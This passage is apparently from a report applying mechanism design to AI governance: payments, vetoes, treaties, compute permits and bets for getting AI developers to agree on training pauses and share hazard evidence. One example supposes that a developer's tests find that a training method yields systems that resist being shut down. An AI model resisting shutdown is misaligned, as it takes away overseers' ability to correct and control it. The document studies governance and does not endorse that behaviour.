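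Faltings (2006) gives an example with two landing slots and four airlines that value a slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1. Giving the slots to the two airlines that value them most produces a total value of 18. The pivotal mechanism would charge those airlines 3 each, which leaves the group with 12 if the payments are lost. Leaving out one airline at random sometimes gives a slot to an airline that values it less, but the group keeps 15 on average.

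Guo and colleagues prove that with *n* participants, the scheme achieves on average at least *(n − 1)/n* of the greatest possible value, provided nobody attaches a negative value to any option. Without a limit on losses, the scheme can do far worse. For example, if the hold cost B 100 instead of 20, leaving B out would produce a hold that made the three developers 70 worse off in total. A regulator that enters a value for the public should ensure that the draw never leaves the public out.

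Nath and Sandholm prove that if there are at least three options, a strategy-proof, budget-balanced scheme that uses no randomness and treats all options alike must completely ignore at least one participant's values. In their analysis, the worst-case loss per participant shrinks in proportion to *1/n*, where *n* is the number of participants, so ignoring one matters little in a large population but much more when there are only a few frontier developers. In their experiments with real data, a simple random scheme lost 5 to 100 times less than the worst case.

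### Fixing the terms in advance

The regulator can also give up making the efficient decision every time. Suppose that, before hearing from anyone, it proposes that A pay 22 to B and 33 to C for the hold. The hold goes ahead only if all three accept. Whatever the others do, each developer should accept if the hold and the payment together leave it better off. With the original values, all three accept, and A, B and C gain 5, 2 and 3 respectively. No money is left over, and nobody can end up worse off by taking part, which the pivotal mechanism doesn't guarantee.

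The drawback is that the regulator has to guess suitable terms. If C's loss were 35 instead of 30, C would refuse the offer of 33 and the hold would fail, even though the hold would still be worth 5 in total. The regulator also can't respond to a refusal with a better offer, because developers that expected one would refuse the first offer to get it.

### Keeping the payment rule uncertain

Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, proposes a way to return the whole surplus without changing the decision. The regulator publishes several payment rules, each of which balances. After the developers have reported, an outside event that nobody can influence determines which rule applies. Nobody knows the odds. Two rules are enough for the joint hold (a minus sign means that the developer receives money):

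| | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal mechanism | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 1 | 50 | −25 | −25 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposal assumes that developers judge each report by the payment rule that would be worst for them. A's worst case is rule 1, under which it pays 50. The worst case for B and C is rule 2, under which they pay nothing. These are the same payments as in the pivotal mechanism. Because each developer's worst case matches the pivotal mechanism for every possible report, honesty remains a dominant strategy for developers who judge reports this way.

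A developer that gives any weight to the other rule has a reason to lie. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that rule 1 applies and reports −29, it expects to receive 14.75 instead of 12.5. Under rule 2, B loses nothing by this lie as long as the hold still goes ahead, so even an extremely cautious B would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Odahara acknowledges the same problem for losing bidders in an auction.

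Announcing the exact odds would not help, because Odahara proves that the method then works only for payments that already balance. Partial information makes the payments larger. In one example, a bidder wins an object worth 9 to it and would normally pay 6. If each of three rules has at least a 27% chance of applying, the bidder pays 14 under one of them.

AI companies routinely make decisions under uncertainty, so they are unlikely to consider only the worst case. They could also learn the odds if the regulator used the scheme repeatedly, or sign side contracts that insured them against particular rules. The proposal is most plausible for a one-off settlement in which nobody is allowed to keep a surplus. When someone can keep the surplus, Odahara considers Bailey–Cavallo rebates more robust, although they would return nothing for the joint hold.

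## Developers and states that can refuse to join

Under the pivotal mechanism, the joint hold leaves B worse off by 20 and C by 30. A voluntary scheme would have to offer each developer at least what it would get by refusing.

The payoff from refusing depends on what the others do next. If the hold needs everyone's consent, a refusal vetoes it, so nobody holds and the refuser gets zero. If the others hold anyway, the refuser can free-ride by training while its rivals do not.

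Free-riding can prevent a full hold even if nobody has private information. Suppose a hold with C alone would be worth 31 to A and one with B alone 21, so A would go ahead with either, and whoever stayed out would gain 8. If B and C can only block the hold, A can pay them the 20 and 30 they need. If each can instead stay out while the other two hold, B needs 28 and C needs 38, and the total of 66 is more than the 60 that A gains. The full hold then fails, although its total value is higher than that of any alternative.

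### What vetoes cost the joint hold

Now suppose that each developer has a veto and that its value for the hold is private and could be anything from −40 to +80. Only Groves mechanisms are efficient and strategy-proof here, and the vetoes limit what they can charge:

1. A Groves mechanism gives each developer the total value of the hold, minus a charge that its own report cannot affect.
2. Every possible type has to accept the charge. If C's loss were 40 instead of 30, the total value would be zero, so C would gain nothing from the hold and would refuse to pay any charge.
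3. C's charge cannot depend on C's report, so it has to be zero when C's loss is 30 too. The same argument applies to A and B, since the hold would not happen if either of them lost 40.

Each developer must therefore end up with the hold's entire value of 10. As in the Groves mechanism with every *hᵢ* at zero, A pays 50, B and C receive a total of 70, and an outsider has to cover the shortfall of 20. Any cost of joining, such as paying for inspectors, would add to this shortfall. If the regulator knew that no developer could lose more than 30, it could charge C 10, and the shortfall would drop to 10.

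The regulator cannot cover this shortfall with surpluses from other cases, because with values between −40 and +80 the scheme never takes in more than it pays out. For example, if the hold were worth +20 to each developer, none would need compensation. But each could still claim to lose almost 40 without stopping the hold, so each would have to receive 40, and the outsider would have to supply 120.

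### Paying a rival to pause

Fixing the terms in advance would avoid the subsidy, but it can block a worthwhile pause. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that requiring only a Bayesian equilibrium, instead of dominant strategies, is not enough to avoid both problems. Its theorem is about a buyer and a seller, but it also covers a developer (the follower) that wants to pay a rival (the leader) to pause. The leader privately knows what a pause would cost it, and the follower privately knows what the pause would be worth.

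Suppose the value of a pause to one developer and its cost to the other are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap. Then no scheme without outside money can both produce a pause exactly when it is worth more than it costs and ensure that each developer, knowing only its own figure, expects to do no worse by joining. By the revelation principle, this result applies to every bargaining procedure.

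Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, derive the theorem from the Groves mechanism:

1. Any efficient scheme in which honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium gives each type the same average payoff as some Groves mechanism.
2. Before any charges, a Groves mechanism gives the whole gain from the pause to each of the two developers. The gain arises only once, so the average deficit equals the average gain.
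3. Charges cannot cover the deficit. A leader with the highest possible cost and a follower with the lowest possible value have too little to gain from a deal to pay their share.

If each figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the average gain is 16.7, and so is the smallest subsidy that would make an efficient scheme possible.

Without a subsidy, the best scheme produces a pause only when the gain exceeds 25, a quarter of the range. A pause would be efficient half the time but happens only 28% of the time. The scheme still captures 84% of the possible gains, because the pauses it misses are the least valuable ones.

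A simple procedure achieves this result. The leader and the follower each name a price at the same time, and they agree on the midpoint if the follower's price is higher. In one equilibrium, the leader asks for 25 plus two thirds of its cost, and the follower offers 8.3 plus two thirds of its value. If the pause costs the leader 40 and is worth 60 to the follower, the leader asks for 51.7 and the follower offers 48.3, so there is no deal. Both can then work out that a deal would have benefited them. Ausubel and colleagues point out that they still have to walk away, because developers that expected a second chance would have named different prices in the first round.

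Honesty can also be a dominant strategy in this example. If the regulator fixes the price at 50 in advance, each developer does best to say truthfully whether it accepts, and the scheme captures 75% of the possible gains. An intermediary that can absorb losses could capture 84% by charging the follower the leader's reported cost plus 25 and paying the leader the follower's reported value minus 25. Neither developer can influence its own price. The intermediary breaks even on average if it is right about how costs and values are distributed, but it would lose 30 on a pause that cost the leader 10 and was worth 90 to the follower.

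The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that a pause is worth more than it costs. For example, if the cost is never above 50 and the value is never below 50, a fixed price of 50 always works. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the theorem also depends on quasi-linear payoffs. Efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse, and that much risk aversion may be more plausible for a small laboratory than for a large company.

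How often the leader pauses also depends on the status quo. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, find that when private gains and losses are uniformly distributed, the most efficient voluntary scheme always favors the status quo. In the example, the leader is free to train unless somebody pays it to stop. If it needed the follower's permission, the best scheme would allow training only when its value to the leader exceeded the harm to the follower by more than 25. The leader would then pause 72% of the time instead of 28%.

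Vetoes do more damage in large groups. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove that when a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's agreement, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero under mild conditions as the number of participants grows. Suppose a hold is equally likely to be worth +3 or −1 to each of a hundred participants, so that it is almost certainly efficient. Anyone could still claim to lose 1, and the claim would almost never change the decision. Everyone would therefore have to be paid about 1 to agree, leaving nobody to fund the payments. There are only a few frontier developers, but a treaty that needed every state's consent could face this problem.

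### Free-riding and the case for compulsion

A safety agreement may be hard to sustain even without vetoes, because outsiders share the benefits. Baliga and Maskin analyze this for communities that can each reduce pollution. Their formulas work equally well for three developers that can fund research into a risk they all face. Suppose that total spending of *r* is worth 2√*r* to each developer, and that those who join an agreement spend the amount that is best for them as a group and share the cost equally:

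| Developers that pay | Total spending | Payoff to each payer | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9 | 3 | – |
| Two | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A developer that leaves the full agreement raises its payoff from 3 to 4. Either of the other two could then leave without losing anything, and if their values differ slightly, the one with the lower value gains by leaving. Spending ends up at 1 instead of 9.

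Members could threaten to abandon the agreement if anyone left. Baliga and Maskin doubt that such threats are credible, since the remaining members would usually do better by continuing. Offering better terms to developers that hold out does not help, because every developer would then hold out. Baliga and Maskin conclude that a government or other authority has to compel participation.

If a regulator can make participation compulsory, the joint hold doesn't need the subsidy of 20, because the regulator can run the pivotal mechanism and let B and C bear their losses. This works for companies under a government's jurisdiction but not for governments, because nobody can force them to join.

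States could instead commit before they know who will lose. If a developer's value for a hold is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +80, the average is +20, so a developer that did not yet know its own value would accept even a rule that always imposed the hold. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) discusses a scheme that balances the budget exactly and makes honesty a Bayesian equilibrium. Participants would accept it before they learned their types, but some would reject it afterwards. The early commitment therefore has to bind B and C once they discover that they lose. Today's developers, however, probably already have a fair idea of whether they would gain or lose.

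### A treaty with a common fund

Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, look for the best treaty among states that cannot be compelled and whose costs of cutting emissions may be known only to themselves. In their model, a country acting alone that gets a fifth of the benefit of its efforts makes a fifth of the ideal effort.

A treaty has to discourage countries from exaggerating their costs and from staying out, and these aims conflict. Charging countries that make little effort discourages exaggeration but gives those with genuinely high costs a reason to stay out. In the best treaty, the countries with the highest costs make no more effort than before and pay into a fund that subsidizes extra effort by others.

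In simulations, letting each country choose between two options achieves most of the possible improvement. The country either pays a fixed contribution, or pays a different one and receives a subsidy for each unit of effort. An AI treaty could similarly let developers choose between paying into a safety fund and receiving a subsidy for each month they paused.

This design assumes that one refusal would return everyone to business as usual. If the other countries carried on without punishing the refuser, no treaty in the model would improve on business as usual. If they could punish it as harshly as possible, they could achieve the ideal outcome, but Martimort and Sand-Zantman consider such threats unrealistic. The first result is so extreme partly because each country in the model is tiny, so its refusal barely affects the others. With only a few developers, a refusal can matter more. If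 A refused to join, for example, there would be no joint hold to free-ride on.

### Threats against outsiders

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows how much a credible threat can achieve. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that they would spread, and both gave Ukraine financial help as it disarmed. In the paper's model, the seller threatens that if a buyer refuses to take part, the object will go to the rival it fears most.

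Suppose a chip maker can sign one exclusive supply contract with either of two developers. The contract is worth 10 to the developer that gets it and costs the other one 30. The chip maker promises to sign with neither if each pays it 29. If only one joins, that developer gets the contract for 9. The payoffs are:

| | Rival joins | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Join | −29 | +1 |
| Refuse | −30 | 0 |

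Joining is a dominant strategy for both developers, but each ends up 29 worse off than if both had refused. The chip maker collects 58 without supplying anything. A scheme may therefore harm every developer even if joining is a dominant strategy for each of them.

The result is weaker when developers have private information, because Jehiel and colleagues then show only that joining and reporting honestly is a Bayesian equilibrium. They also assume that the seller can commit to its threats. A safety agency could hardly threaten to give its best chips to a refuser's most reckless rival, since doing so would increase the danger.

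A threat to exclude refusers from a market is more believable if carrying it out harms the excluding countries little. Exclusion could also remove the shortfall in the joint hold. With values between −40 and +80, the pivotal mechanism never leaves a developer more than 40 worse off. If exclusion would leave every developer worse off by more than that, all of them would join, and nobody would have to supply outside money. The threat would be weaker against a state program that does not depend on foreign customers or suppliers.

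### Shared rights and compute permits

The leader and the follower could not bargain efficiently because the leader started with the whole right to train. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) consider partners who each own a share of an asset and privately know what the whole asset is worth to them. If their values are independent and come from the same distribution, partners with equal shares can always transfer the asset to whoever values it most without outside money, but a single owner and its potential buyers cannot guarantee this. With two partners and uniformly distributed values, an efficient transfer is always possible as long as neither owns more than 79% of the asset.

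Suppose the asset is a permit for one very large training run. A sole owner knows it can only sell, so it wants to exaggerate the permit's value, while a buyer wants to understate it. A developer that owns half does not know whether it will buy or sell, so its incentives to exaggerate and to understate partly cancel out.

The division of ownership affects how much the regulator can charge developers to participate. When values for the permit range from 0 to 100, a Groves mechanism without charges has an average deficit of 16.7, whether one developer owns the whole permit or each owns half. With a single owner, the types that benefit least gain nothing, so the regulator cannot charge for participation. With equal shares, a developer benefits least if it values the permit at 50, and even then it gains 12.5 on average. The regulator can therefore charge each developer 12.5, and the total of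 25 more than covers the deficit.

Cramton and colleagues also design a bidding game that makes the transfer. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the permit and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, a developer that values the permit at 60 bids 18, and one that values it at 40 bids 8. The first pays 10 for a half worth 30 to it, but the second loses 10, because the half it gives up is worth 20 to it. The second is willing to play because it expects to gain on average, but that expectation depends on accurate beliefs about its rival. Equal shares restore efficiency in Bayesian equilibrium, but not in dominant strategies.

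These results are relevant to proposals for tradable AI permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of computing hardware and robots, and companies buy permits at auction and trade them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping the computation used to run AI for consumers, but not the computation used for training. A government that auctions permits avoids the problem of the privately informed owner, because it can fix its minimum price in advance and keep the revenue.

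Rival states without a common treasury would first have to agree on who owned the permits. Bargaining would be inefficient if the current leader received them all. It would also be inefficient if they were allocated by lottery, even if the winner could resell them. Cramton and colleagues discuss a US plan to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery, and suggest that applicants would do better to treat their chances of winning as ownership shares and then use the bidding game.

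Trading also becomes more efficient with more traders. In one example that Cramton and colleagues cite, where traders' valuations are uniformly distributed, a market with six buyers and six sellers captures over 99% of the possible gains. The market for ordinary computing capacity could have enough traders to be this efficient, but the market for frontier training permits might not.

Dividing the permits equally may be the hardest part. A state that already controls most of the world's advanced computing capacity would have to give up a large advantage to accept an equal share, so it could refuse. The model also assumes that one developer's use of a permit does not harm the others. Each permit goes to the developer that values it most, even if that developer is the least careful, so safety depends on the cap and on the rules for using a permit.

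### A matchmaker that pays for itself

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that needs no permanent outside funding. A matchmaker finds AI laboratories that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research, and arranges a deal between them. It charges a Pigouvian fee, equal to the expected harm from the resulting acceleration of AI development, and spends the money on making AI safer. Laboratories use the matchmaker if the fee is less than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. A laboratory that bypasses the matchmaker loses access to future deals.

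The proposal is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite because its participation conditions treat the value of each deal as known and split the gain equally. If each laboratory privately knew what a deal was worth to it or would cost it, some worthwhile deals would fail, and raising money from the deals would make more of them fail. In the uniform example, an intermediary earns the most by charging the buyer the seller's cost plus 50 and paying the seller the buyer's value minus 50. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and nobody loses by taking part. But deals happen only when the gain exceeds 50, so half of the possible gains are lost, and the intermediary earns an average of 4.2 per pair.

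The fee may also be too large for any deal to go ahead. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin, but a fee that equals the expected harm cannot be set at whatever level seems reasonable. If a deal raises the laboratories' combined value by a fraction *g*, the proposed fee is

*2gλe^(−λτ)D / μ*

Here *D* is the damage from an unsafe deployment, *λ* is the rate of progress in safety research, *τ* is the time spent on that research before deployment, and *μ* is the growth rate of the laboratories' value. If *λ* is 0.1 a year, *τ* is 5 years and *μ* is 0.2 a year, the fee is about 0.61*gD*. The gain is *g* times the laboratories' combined value, so *g* cancels out, and they will make a deal only if together they are worth more than 61% of *D*, or $6.1 trillion if *D* is $10 trillion. If the disaster were much larger, there would be no deals. That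 is the right result if the deals are that dangerous, but it would also leave no money for safety research.

Kapelko assigns a payoff of zero to a laboratory that declines a deal, whatever its rivals do. In practice, the laboratory could benefit from safety research that others funded, which would encourage free-riding. It could also fall behind rivals that cooperate, and might join only to avoid that, much like the developers facing the chip maker. The participation conditions omit both effects, so they do not establish that joining is a dominant strategy or that members are better off with the scheme than without it.

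Exclusion, like the loss of a licence, is a weak threat to a laboratory that expects to win the race soon. Kapelko acknowledges that government programs could bypass the matchmaker, but argues that rival states are already unlikely to cooperate with each other. But those states could keep racing, and the matchmaker has no payment or penalty to give them a reason to stop.

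## When one developer's evidence about risk matters to everyone

The payments for the joint hold depend on the assumption of private values. That assumption is reasonable for the cost of a delay, but not for evidence about a shared hazard. If B's tests show that a widely used training method produces systems that resist being shut down, the hold is worth more to A as well, even if A has not heard about the tests. The Groves argument then fails, even with unlimited outside money.

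Suppose two developers each reduce their evidence about a hazard to a number from 0 to 10, which economists call a signal. A hold is worth *s₁ + s₂ − 5* to each developer, where *s₁* and *s₂* are the two signals. The true signals are 2 and 4, so the hold is worth 1 to each. Neither developer can work out its own value alone, so the regulator asks for the signals, calculates both values and orders a hold if their total is positive. It then pays each developer the other's calculated value, as in a Groves mechanism.

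If developer 1 honestly reports 2, it receives a payment of 1. If it reports 9, the regulator calculates that the hold is worth 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 to developer 2 and pays developer 1 that amount. The hold goes ahead either way and is actually worth 1 to developer 1, so lying raises its total payoff from 2 to 9. With private values, a developer could change its payment only by changing the decision, but here its report also changes the regulator's estimate of the other developer's value.

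### Fixing the payment at the tipping point

The regulator can remove this incentive by calculating each developer's payment from the lowest signal that would trigger the hold, instead of from the signal the developer reports. When developer 2 reports 4, the lowest signal from developer 1 that would trigger the hold is 1. At that signal, the hold would be worth 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 to developer 2, so developer 1 receives nothing whether it reports 2 or 9. Developer 2 also receives nothing, by the same calculation. This example needs no payments because the two developers always agree about whether a hold is worthwhile.

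Payments matter when the developers' interests differ. Suppose each gives only half weight to the other's evidence, so that a hold is worth *s₁ + ½s₂ − 3.75* to developer 1 and *s₂ + ½s₁ − 3.75* to developer 2. A hold is still efficient when the signals add up to more than 5:

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True signal | 2 | 4 |
| Value of the hold | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Tipping point | 1 | 3 |
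| Other's value at the tipping point | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Payoff after the transfer | 1 | 1 |

Developer 1 receives 0.75 and developer 2 pays 0.25, so the regulator has to add 0.5. If developer 1's signal were 1.5 instead of 2, the hold would leave it 0.25 worse off, and without a payment it would understate its evidence to prevent the hold. The 0.75 payment makes developer 1 indifferent to the hold exactly at the tipping point, so it wants the hold only when its signal is above that point. It cannot change the amount of the payment.

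Honesty is therefore an ex post equilibrium. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that payments of this kind work for any number of developers and options, under a condition on how signals affect values. The regulator needs to know the formulas that turn signals into values, but not how likely different signals are. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, remove the need to know the formulas by letting each bidder state what it would pay for each value the object might have to its rival.

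Without monetary transfers, few useful rules make honesty an ex post equilibrium. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, study a choice between a safe and a risky option where each participant gives the other's signal a weight between 0 and 1. Some useful rules work when the weight is exactly 0 or 1. At any weight in between, the only deterministic rules that work are constant ones, which choose the same option whatever the participants report.

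Two cases that differ only in developer 2's signal show why. Developer 2 prefers the risky option in both, but the change in its signal reverses developer 1's preference. If the rule chose differently in the two cases, developer 2 could get the risky option in either case by reporting the signal that led to it. So the rule must choose the same option in both. Pairs like this connect every combination of preferences, so the rule must choose the same option for all of them. Even a dictatorship, where one developer's preference decides the outcome, fails because the dictator would sometimes change its mind if it learned what the other developer knew.

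The tipping-point payments do not make honesty a dominant strategy. In the version where a hold is worth *s₁ + s₂ − 5* to each developer, both would lose 2 from a hold if the true signals were 1 and 2. If developer 2 reports 4.5, an honest developer 1 brings the total to 5.5 and loses 2 when the hold goes ahead. It would do better to report 0, which would prevent the hold. Developer 2 need not be malicious, since a badly calibrated test could produce the 4.5. Developer 1 has a reason to lower its own report even if it only suspects an exaggeration.

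According to *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely, 2019), such mechanisms generally lack dominant strategies and have many inefficient equilibria. In the example, both developers always reporting 10 is an equilibrium. A single report of 10 triggers the hold, so neither developer can change the result by telling the truth, even when both signals are zero and each developer loses 5 from the hold.

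### When more danger makes a hold more costly to its discoverer

The condition that Jehiel and Moldovanu impose is a form of single crossing. If a developer's signal makes an option more attractive to the developer itself, relative to some alternative, it must also make that option better in total. For a yes-or-no hold, this means that

*∂vᵢ/∂sᵢ and Σⱼ ∂vⱼ/∂sᵢ must have the same sign*

where the sum includes developer *i*. Evidence of a hazard that threatens everyone should usually satisfy this. Information about capability may not, because a more advanced developer can lose more from a hold at the same time as everyone else gains more from it.

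Suppose a developer's capability *k* is either 1 or 3. A hold costs the developer 10*k* and is worth 16*k* − 12 to everyone else. The net benefit is −6 if *k* is 1 and +6 if *k* is 3, so only the advanced developer should hold. That developer would admit to being advanced only if a hold paid at least 30 more than no hold. But a payment that large would also attract the less advanced developer, which loses only 10 by holding. Payments for expensive tests attracted developers with cheaper tests in the same way. No set of payments avoids this problem, but a capability test that the less advanced developer could not pass would.

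In Dasgupta and Maskin's version of the problem, two companies want to drill for oil on the same land. Company 1 has lower fixed costs and company 2 has lower costs per unit, so company 2 should drill if the field is large, but only company 1 knows its size. Company 1 wants the drilling rights more when there is more oil, even though that strengthens the case for giving them to company 2. Their argument assumes that only the winner can measure how much oil there turns out to be.

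### Several secrets and one report

A developer usually has several relevant pieces of private information, including how capable its systems are, what a delay would cost and what its safety tests have found. Its view of a hold depends on a mixture of these facts, while its rivals need only some of them. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, makes this point about a bidder with separate estimates of a common value and its private value. The other bidders care only about the common-value estimate, so a single figure for the bidder's total value can't capture everything that matters.

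Suppose developer 1 has evidence *e* and a private cost *c*. A hold is worth *e* − *c* to developer 1 and *e* − 4 to everyone else. Compare two types:

| Evidence | Cost | Value to developer 1 | Value to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The regulator should order a hold only for the type with the stronger evidence. But payments cannot separate the two:

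1. As in the joint hold, once the others' reports are fixed, developer 1's payment can depend only on the decision.
2. Both types gain 1 from a hold, so they have the same preferences over decisions and payments. They can honestly choose different decisions only if both are indifferent, which requires the payment without a hold to be exactly 1 higher.
3. Now reduce both costs by 0.5. The efficient decisions stay the same, but each type gains 1.5 from a hold, so the payment without a hold would have to be exactly 1.5 higher. It cannot be both.

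Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that the problem remains when honesty only has to be a Bayesian equilibrium, provided that the developers' signals are independent. They place no limit on outside money. Their result also covers a developer with exactly one signal for each option, such as separate evidence about how much danger would remain under licensing and under a pause. Efficiency then requires

*aₖ / aₘ = Aₖ / Aₘ*

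for any two options *k* and *m* that could be best. Here *aₖ* is the effect of the developer's signal about option *k* on its own value for that option, and *Aₖ* is the effect on the total.

If a unit of evidence about either the pause or licensing changes the developer's own value for that option by 1, its choices between them can reflect only the difference between its two signals, which weights them equally. If the same unit changes the total value to everyone by 3 for the pause but by 2 for licensing, the regulator needs to weight the signals 3 to 2. The developer's relative weights match the regulator's automatically with private values, or when each signal affects everyone equally, and otherwise only by coincidence.

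A regulator might accept less than full efficiency. In the example with evidence and costs, it could base the decision on *e* − *c* alone. If both types in the table are equally likely, it should order a hold for both, which produces an average gain of 1 instead of the 1.5 that full information would allow. This simplification is straightforward with only two options, but Jehiel and Moldovanu say that finding the best achievable scheme is a difficult mathematical problem when a developer cares about more than two.

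The result is more restrictive if a regulator wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on developers' beliefs about each other. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that when values are interdependent and private information has several dimensions, the only deterministic rules that make honesty an ex post equilibrium are generically constant, meaning that any exceptions depend on special relationships between the values. The regulator is then back to choosing a rule without asking anyone, even though it can use unlimited payments.

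One exception is additive values, such as *e* − *c* plus a term that depends on the rival's evidence. A rule based on *e* − *c* can work there because a developer's evidence always trades off against its cost at the same rate. But the importance of one developer's finding may well depend on another's progress. For example, a flaw in a common safety technique matters more if a rival is about to use the technique on a much stronger system.

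Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, give an example where a prize is worth *pᵢ + cᵢcⱼ* to participant *i*, who knows *pᵢ* and *cᵢ* but not the rival's *cⱼ*. Two possible types of participant, one with *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4 and the other with *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.8, both value the prize at 0.7 if the rival's *c* is 0.5, but at 0.9 and 1.1 respectively if it is 1. The regulator therefore cannot combine *p* and *c* into a single number before it hears from the rival. If the prize must go to one of the two participants, the only rules that can be implemented in ex post equilibrium are constant ones, which ignore what the participants report.

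A second-price auction still responds to the signals in this example if the bidders know how the signals are distributed. In one equilibrium, a bidder would not want to change its bid after seeing its rival's bid, but it might after learning the evidence behind that bid. A non-constant rule may also leave developers with only small gains from lying if they care little about each other's evidence. The theorem rules out exact guarantees but does not measure those gains.

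Bikhchandani shows that the impossibility also depends on outcomes that affect more than one participant. When a seller can keep an object, and no bidder cares which rival gets it, an auction can respond to several kinds of information and still make honesty an ex post equilibrium. The drawback is that the seller keeps the object when the two highest values are close. This exception does not cover a joint hold, which affects every developer, or a permit for a large training run that could endanger a rival.

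### Payments after the results are known

In 2004, the economist Claudio Mezzetti proposed a way around the impossibility of efficiency. The regulator bases its decision on the developers' reports but settles the payments only after the developers have experienced the results. Each developer then reports what the decision turned out to be worth to it, and the regulator pays each developer the value that the others report.

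When the signals are 2 and 4, developer 2 finds that the hold was worth 1, whatever developer 1 reported at the start, so developer 1 no longer gains by reporting 9. The scheme also separates the two types with different evidence and costs, because a hold now gives one of them −1 and the other 3, including the payment for the hold's effect on everyone else. Each developer wants the regulator to make the efficient decision as long as the others are honest. The scheme is robust to uncertain priors because the developers do not need to know the odds of each other's signals.

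It does not make honesty dominant. If developer 2 reports 4.5 when its signal is 2, an honest developer 1 with a signal of 1 still causes a harmful hold. Developers also gain nothing by being honest in the second round, since a developer's report there affects only what the others receive. A developer that wanted to hurt a competitor could say the hold had been worthless. The regulator would do better to measure the results itself where it can.

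Catastrophic risk is much harder to handle this way, because most of the value of a hold comes from the disasters it prevents. Nobody can observe prevented disasters, so the regulator would have to charge developers for disasters that happen without a hold. A developer whose assets cover only a small part of the harm may still gain by hiding its evidence, and one that thinks a disaster is unlikely will give the charge even less weight. Mezzetti's scheme is better suited to harms that are frequent, small enough for developers to pay for, and measurable within months, such as fraud or service failures.

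### Bets on what rivals have found

In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Crémer and McLean (1988) use the information that participants have about one another. If two developers test similar systems, their results are likely to be correlated, so a developer that has found a hazard has more reason than one that has not to expect its rival to find one. The regulator can use this difference in expectations to design a bet that is fair to an honest developer and bad for a dishonest one.

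Suppose a developer would gain 30 by hiding a hazard. Anyone who reports a clean result must accept a bet that pays if the rival also reports a clean result and loses if the rival reports a hazard. Let *m* be the probability that the two results match, whichever result the developer has. To deter hiding, the loss has to be greater than

*30m / (2m − 1)*

with a winning payment that keeps the bet fair for a developer whose result really is clean. The minimum stakes rise steeply as the correlation weakens:

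| Probability of a match | Payment if the rival reports clean | Loss if the rival reports a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40 |
| 55% | 135 | 165 |
| 51% | 735 | 765 |

A developer with assets of 100 could cover only the loss in the top row. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, notes that Robert had already shown that Crémer and McLean's result fails under limited liability or risk aversion. Obara (2003) observes that nobody seems to use such sophisticated mechanisms in practice, and discusses limited liability and unrealistic assumptions about shared priors as possible explanations.

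For catastrophic risks, the bets have one advantage over Mezzetti's payments, because the regulator can settle the bets without waiting for a disaster. But bets on evidence of a rare hazard can require very large stakes. Suppose a rival has a 3% chance of finding the hazard if the developer has found it, and a 1% chance otherwise. A developer that reports a clean result would then have to risk more than 1,485 to win slightly more than 15. An honest developer would lose that larger amount one time in a hundred, because its rival found a hazard that it had missed.

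When the stakes are large, small errors in the probabilities can also cause large losses. Suppose the regulator sets the stakes in the bottom row of the table because it thinks the results match 51% of the time. A developer that has a clean result and thinks they match 50% of the time would expect to lose 15 by reporting honestly. It might refuse to take part, or claim to have found a hazard. Rival laboratories that keep their methods secret could easily disagree by much more than one percentage point.

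Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that Crémer and McLean's result also depends on which priors the analyst allows. The result can fail when a developer's beliefs about its rivals do not reveal its own preferences. For instance, two developers with the same test results but different costs would make the same predictions about a rival's results, so no bet on those results could distinguish them. This matters less to a regulator than to a seller trying to maximize revenue, because the regulator can use Groves payments to learn the costs once the bets have produced honest evidence.

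When developers' values are private but sufficiently correlated, the regulator could instead use bets to recover the subsidy that vetoes make necessary in the joint hold. The bets would go in the part of each Groves payment that depends only on the other developers' reports, so honest reporting would remain a dominant strategy. But a developer's willingness to join would depend on what it expected its rivals to report, and some developers would end up worse off for having joined.

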